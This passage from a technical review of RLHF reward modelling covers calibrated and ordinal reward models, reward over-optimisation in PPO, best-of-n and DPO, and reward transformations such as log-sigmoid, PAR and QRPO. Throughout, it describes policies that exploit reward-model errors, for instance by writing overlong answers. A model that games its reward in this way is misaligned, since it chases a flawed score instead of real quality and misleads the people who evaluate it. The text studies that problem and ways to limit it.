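In simulated control tasks, policies trained on ResponseRank's rewards generally did better, but the difference was often within the margin of error. Kaufmann and colleagues did not train a language model on these rewards.

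### Scores with an absolute meaning

Instead of a single number, a reward model can give a probability to each point on a rating scale. The method in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reads off the probabilities that a language model assigns to the digits 1 to 9. The chance that the chosen answer beats the rejected one is then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p(i \mid x,y_w) \sum_{j<i} p(j \mid x,y_l),$$

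and training maximises it. A spread-out distribution indicates that the model is uncertain about an answer's quality, which a single score cannot do.

Comparisons alone still don't determine the size of the gap. An answer certain to score 6 beats one certain to score 5 with probability 1, the same probability as for a certain 9 against a certain 1. The paper therefore adds labels of bad, normal or good, which shift an answer's probability towards scores of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively.

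On a test of role-play answers, a Bradley-Terry model averaged 66.3% across four measures of ranking and selection. Adding a margin raised the average to 67.9%. The nine-point scale reached 68.1% without quality labels and 70.2% with them, so most of its gain over the margin came from the labels rather than the output format.

### Are the gaps calibrated?

A reward model's gaps are *calibrated* if they predict how often people choose each answer. Among all pairs with a gap of 2, for example, people should choose the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time.

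A model can pass this test and still be wrong about every pair. The network that gave all 1,000 pairs a gap of 1.2 is perfectly calibrated, because the better answer wins 77% of the time overall. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) extends the distinction to rankings. A weak form of calibration checks one predicted probability at a time and lets errors on different prompts cancel out, while a stronger form checks the whole predicted distribution. The paper proves that a model whose full rankings are calibrated in the strong sense also has calibrated pairwise and top-place predictions, but the reverse does not hold.

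Thies and colleagues applied their measures to existing reward models and found that calibration correlates strongly, but not perfectly, with benchmark accuracy. The most accurate reward model will therefore tend to have better-calibrated gaps between its scores, but developers should check those gaps before using them as training targets.

The ordinal reward model also improved on a calibration test. On RewardBench, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points without quality labels and 5.2 with them, compared with 26.7 for the baseline Qwen model. But the test grouped scores into bad, normal and good, and checked them against ratings that GPT-4o and people had verified. It measured whether the model rated individual answers correctly, not whether the gaps between its scores matched the share of people who preferred one answer to another.

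Testing that would require pairs that many people have judged. MultiPref has four judgements per pair, which would allow a rough test for small and medium gaps, but large gaps would need far more judgements.

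## When does following the exact score do harm?

Reward gaps can be well calibrated on ordinary answers and still push a policy towards bad answers in training. Training moves the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, which can score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. The more closely the policy follows the scores, the more it favours both kinds of answer.

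Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, and one that scores 6 points above average is only 3 points better. The expected error has tripled, so the highest scores are the least reliable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that the share of a high score's distance above average that reflects true quality is, on average, the variance of true quality divided by the sum of the variances of true quality and error.

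Under this rule, true quality still rises with the score, only more slowly. In their experiments it eventually fell.

### How far a reward model can be trusted

Human judgements cost too much for an experiment of this size, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels, and then optimised language models against the proxies with best-of-n and PPO. The proxy's score kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the true reward well:

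$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The formula came from runs with $n$ up to 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

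Independent normal errors can't produce this fall, so the proxies must also have had errors that were systematic or unusually large among extreme answers. A bias towards length is one example. The longer of two ordinary summaries may often be better, but a policy can learn to write summaries far longer than any the labellers saw.

A KL penalty did not make the scores more trustworthy. At any given distance from the starting policy, the true reward was the same with or without it, so the penalty worked like stopping early. The three authors warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early can still be useful. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output when training Pythia models on TL;DR. For the model with 2.8 billion parameters, every run with the bonus over-optimised and failed to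 beat the fine-tuned model, even at low learning rates. Runs with the KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate at least ten times higher. They ran each setting only once.

How far a policy can safely move should depend on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit in a simplified setting, where the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence and $p$ the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

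$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because no method can select well among answers without information about them. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies at most about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean.

This limit applies whether the developer uses the comparisons in a ranking loss, a reward-matching loss, or any other way. It also grows very slowly, since doubling the useful KL divergence requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

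The assumption of independence is unrealistic because reward models generalise from one answer to others. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 99.0% for $\log M$. The gains from more comparisons therefore diminish quickly, but the data barely distinguish the two logarithmic forms. The fit was about equally good for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the proxy's scores, and for a policy weighted by the exponential of the scores, which uses their size.

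### Ranking losses over-optimise too

Over-optimization also occurs in DPO, which uses no separate reward model or scores. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes on TL;DR with DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC, using seven values of $\beta$ for each. Under all three losses, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose with the KL divergence and then fell. The formula given above for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves. When $\beta$ allowed the policy to move far from its starting point, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

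Discarding the size of the reward therefore does not by itself protect against over-optimisation, because a model trained with a ranking loss still learns any bias in how the answers are ordered. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. IPO's finite target seems to have helped, although that target is the same for every pair.

A developer can't easily predict the decline from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs had no visible relationship with the win rate.

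Later work has confirmed the problem and tried to fix the loss function. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) treated a reward model's scores on TL;DR as the true reward and found that DPO's performance with a small $\beta$ peaked after 30–40% of the data. They attribute this to the fixed dataset, because the squared term in DPO's loss approximates a KL penalty only while the policy would still write answers like those in the data.

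Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by the two answers' probability ratios, $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, up to a cap. If both answers become a tenth as likely as before, the pair counts a hundredth as much. Answers that the policy has stopped producing therefore have less and less effect on training. On HH, this raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 71.1% to 74.0%. The method needs neither new samples nor reward scores.

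Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, address the case where both answers in a pair become rare. Despite the title, their method does not rescale a reward model's scores. It adds a penalty to the DPO loss that keeps the combined probability of the two answers near its starting value:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2,$$

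where the bar means that they adjust each probability for the answer's length. The policy can still shift probability from the loser to the winner, but it pays for moving it to texts outside the pair.

With Llama 3.1 8B, adding the penalty to DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.7% to 25.0%. It also raised the average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning to 3.0 points above the starting model's, whereas plain DPO lowered it by 3.3 points. The penalty does not reliably help with every loss, though. Adding it to SimPO reduced the same model's win rate from 26.7% to 25.5%.

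### Making very high scores count for less

A developer who has a reward model can transform its scores before training on them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one transformation from the same starting point as BRAIn, the distribution of good answers, but they define "good" differently. In BRAIn, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's chance of being good by the same factor. Wang and his co-authors call an answer good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference answer with score $r_{\text{ref}}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model that probability is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, and the reward that leads to the desired policy is its logarithm:

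$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Below the reference, the transformed score rises almost in a straight line with the raw score, so improving a poor answer counts nearly in full. Above the reference, the curve flattens. Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, training on the raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten, although few people would notice a difference between the answers and the reward model probably can't measure it. Training on the transformed scores increases that relative probability by about 1%.

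The transformation works only if it both subtracts the reference score and applies the log-sigmoid. Subtraction alone does not change the optimal policy, because it shifts all scores for a given prompt by the same amount. The log-sigmoid alone did worse than the raw score, because it treats zero as the reference score on every prompt, and comparisons do not determine where zero lies.

The experiments used PPO to train a small PaLM 2 model on HH. The reference for helpfulness was the score that about 85% of the starting model's answers fall below, and the reference for harmlessness was the score of a polite refusal. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every KL divergence, whether the judge was a separate, larger reward model or a larger PaLM 2. It also reduced the model's tendency to format answers as lists and to tell people to consult a professional, both of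 which the raw reward had encouraged.

Adding two transformed scores also differs from adding raw ones. If one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness, their raw scores have the same sum. After the transformation, the balanced answer becomes 1.8 times as likely relative to the other, because the sum now represents the chance of being good in both respects, provided the two judgements are independent.

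Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_j)\big),$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_m$ are answers from the reference policy. This is the chance that a Bradley-Terry judge prefers the answer to a random one of those. It is the same kind of bounded reward as in IPO's objective, but PAR computes it from a reward model's scores, and so retains information about the gaps that hard labels remove.

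The table shows how much reward the policy gains when an answer's raw score rises by 2, with a single reference answer.

| Score relative to the reference | Raw | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −4 to −2 | 2 | 1.89 | 0.10 |
| From 0 to 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| From 4 to 6 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Under both transformations, improving an answer that already scores well adds almost no reward. Improving a poor answer adds the most reward under the log-sigmoid but little under PAR. PAR's rewards also stay between 0 and 1, which makes them easier to predict for the critic, the extra network that PPO uses.

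Fu and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on UltraFeedback using PPO and several versions of the same reward. After one pass over the data, DeepSeek-V3 compared each resulting model with the fine-tuned model, so a 50% win rate means no change.

| Reward given to PPO | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
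| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Training on the raw score ruined the policy. Standardising the score didn't help, since it sets no upper limit, and clipping sets a limit that rises with the running mean. Simple rescaling did almost as well as PAR, so bounding the reward may matter more than the exact shape of the curve.

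A careful developer would see smaller differences than these. The KL penalty in these runs was very weak, and in a separate test, a penalty ten times stronger than the baseline's also improved the win rate when training on the raw score. The table also reports the policy at a fixed point in training. PAR gains little if the best checkpoint of each run is used instead, according to the paper that introduced it. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the choice of when to stop training matters less. On Qwen3-4B, training on the raw score caused no collapse.

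### Quantile rewards

A more drastic step is to replace each score with the answer's rank among the reference policy's answers. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, define the reward as

$$r_q(x,y) = P_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\big),$$

the share of reference answers that score no higher. An answer with an absurdly high score then counts no more than any other answer at the top.

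The change also solves an old difficulty. Most of the losses discussed so far compare answers to the same prompt to cancel the partition function $Z(x)$. This is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's answers, and rare high scores dominate that average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that, with normally distributed scores and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples. Quantiles, however, are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores looked like, as long as ties are rare. The average becomes a simple integral:

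$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big).$$

With $Z$ known, a single answer has its own target, and the loss needs no second answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_q(x,y) - \beta\log Z - \beta\rho_\theta(y)\big)^2\Big].$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the best possible answer should become ten times as likely as under the reference policy, an answer that beats 77% of the others should keep the same probability, and a median answer should become about one-fifteenth as likely. This loss rises if the probabilities of two answers both fall toward zero, whereas DPO's loss need not.

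QRPO uses only the order of rewards, although its inventors present it as a way to learn from absolute rewards. The four summaries A, B, C and D would have quantiles of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 whether B scored almost as high as A or far below it. QRPO's optimal policy is the one that Gui and colleagues derived for the highest win rate at a given KL divergence. Unlike DPO, QRPO uses order to set a finite target that depends on how good the answer is. QRPO requires sampling and scoring reference answers for every prompt before training, and using more of them gave better results.

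REBEL, which matches the raw gaps in reward, did worse than DPO on LeetCode programming problems, even though the reward was the share of tests a program passed when run, not a learned model's score. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed 20.9% of tests before this training, 26.1% after REBEL, 30.2% after DPO and 32.7% after QRPO. QRPO's lead over DPO is not much larger than the uncertainty.

In chat experiments, QRPO and REBEL produced policies less biased towards length than DPO and SimPO did. Matrenok and colleagues attribute this to using the reward directly instead of first turning it into preferences. QRPO ignores the size of the raw reward gaps, so that size can't be the whole reason. QRPO and REBEL do both have finite targets that differ from one pair of answers to another.

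### When the scores are too close together

Flattening the top of the reward curve can slow training, because policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn from differences in reward among the policy's answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a reward model's scores vary little over the initial policy's answers, both its own reward and the true reward rise slowly, however accurately the model ranks the answers.

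If a policy chooses between two answers and writes the better one with probability $p$, the gradient of its mean reward with respect to the log-odds of the better answer is $p(1-p)\Delta_r$, where $\Delta_r$ is the reward gap between the answers. Two reward models can both rank the pair correctly and still give different gradients. When $p = 0.5$, a gap of 2 gives a gradient of 0.5, and a gap of 0.02 gives 0.005.

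If every gap between scores were too small by the same factor, the developer could fix this by multiplying all the scores by a constant. It is harder to fix a reward model that separates excellent answers from terrible ones but gives nearly equal scores to everything a particular policy writes. Such a reward model may train one policy well and another poorly, and a benchmark that measures only accuracy doesn't show which policies it will train well.

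This qualifies Sun, Shen and Ton's view that a reward model only needs to rank answers in the right order. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer however small its margin, but a policy gradient depends on the size of the margin.

### Group normalisation in GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the *DeepSeekMath* paper introduced in 2024, rescales the scores separately for each prompt. The policy writes a group of answers, and each answer's weight in the update is

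$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}.$$

The table applies this formula to the two sets of scores for summaries A to D, and to a third set in which the gaps between the first case's scores are one-tenth as large.

| Scores of A, B, C, D | Weights in GRPO |
|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.8, 0.0, −1.0 | +1.04, +0.88, −0.56, −1.36 |
| 2.0, 0.0, −0.5, −1.0 | +1.65, −0.11, −0.55, −0.99 |
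| 0.20, 0.18, 0.00, −0.10 | +1.04, +0.88, −0.56, −1.36 |

B gets a large positive weight when it is nearly as good as A and a slightly negative weight when it isn't, although it ranks second in both cases. As in Kaddour's TPO, differences in scale between prompts disappear, so the first and third rows give identical updates, even though a Bradley-Terry judge would prefer A to D 95% of the time in the first row and only 57% of the time in the third.

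Dividing rewards by their standard deviation solves the problem of a flat reward, but it also magnifies small reward differences between answers of nearly equal quality. If those differences are mostly the reward model's error, the policy learns the error as strongly as it would learn a real difference in quality.

Sun and colleagues compare this normalisation to the softmax in the KL loss of RPO. The two have a similar effect on extreme scores but differ on small ones. If the policy starts from equal implicit rewards, the softmax gives A a weight of +0.25 in the first row and +0.03 in the third, so a near-tie still leads to a small update.

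Pass-or-fail rewards differ from a reward model's scores because a pass means the same thing on every problem. If one of eight answers is correct, it gets a weight of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If four are correct, the correct answers get +1 and the incorrect ones −1. Compared with subtracting the mean alone, also dividing by the standard deviation increases the first problem's weights relative to the second's by a factor of about 1.5. If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, the scores don't vary and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

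### How training uses scores now

Few current methods train the policy on a reward model's unmodified output. Çağatan and Akgün describe normalising this output and subtracting the KL penalty from it as standard steps, and GRPO adds its own normalisation for each prompt. These steps make training steadier, but they do not correct wrong scores.

When Fu and colleagues repeated their tests on HH with several training algorithms, PAR clearly helped with PPO and another method that trains a critic, but helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. They take this as a sign that much of PAR's benefit comes from steadier critics. DPO, which uses no reward scores, was already a strong baseline on the same data.

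Developers are also changing where scores come from. Matrenok and colleagues point to reward models trained by regression on ratings and to rewards a program can check, such as the share of tests passed. These scores have a scale that comparisons alone can't supply, so discarding it loses more information. But a learned reward model can still be wrong about the answers it scores highest, as in NVIDIA's experiments with one trained by regression.
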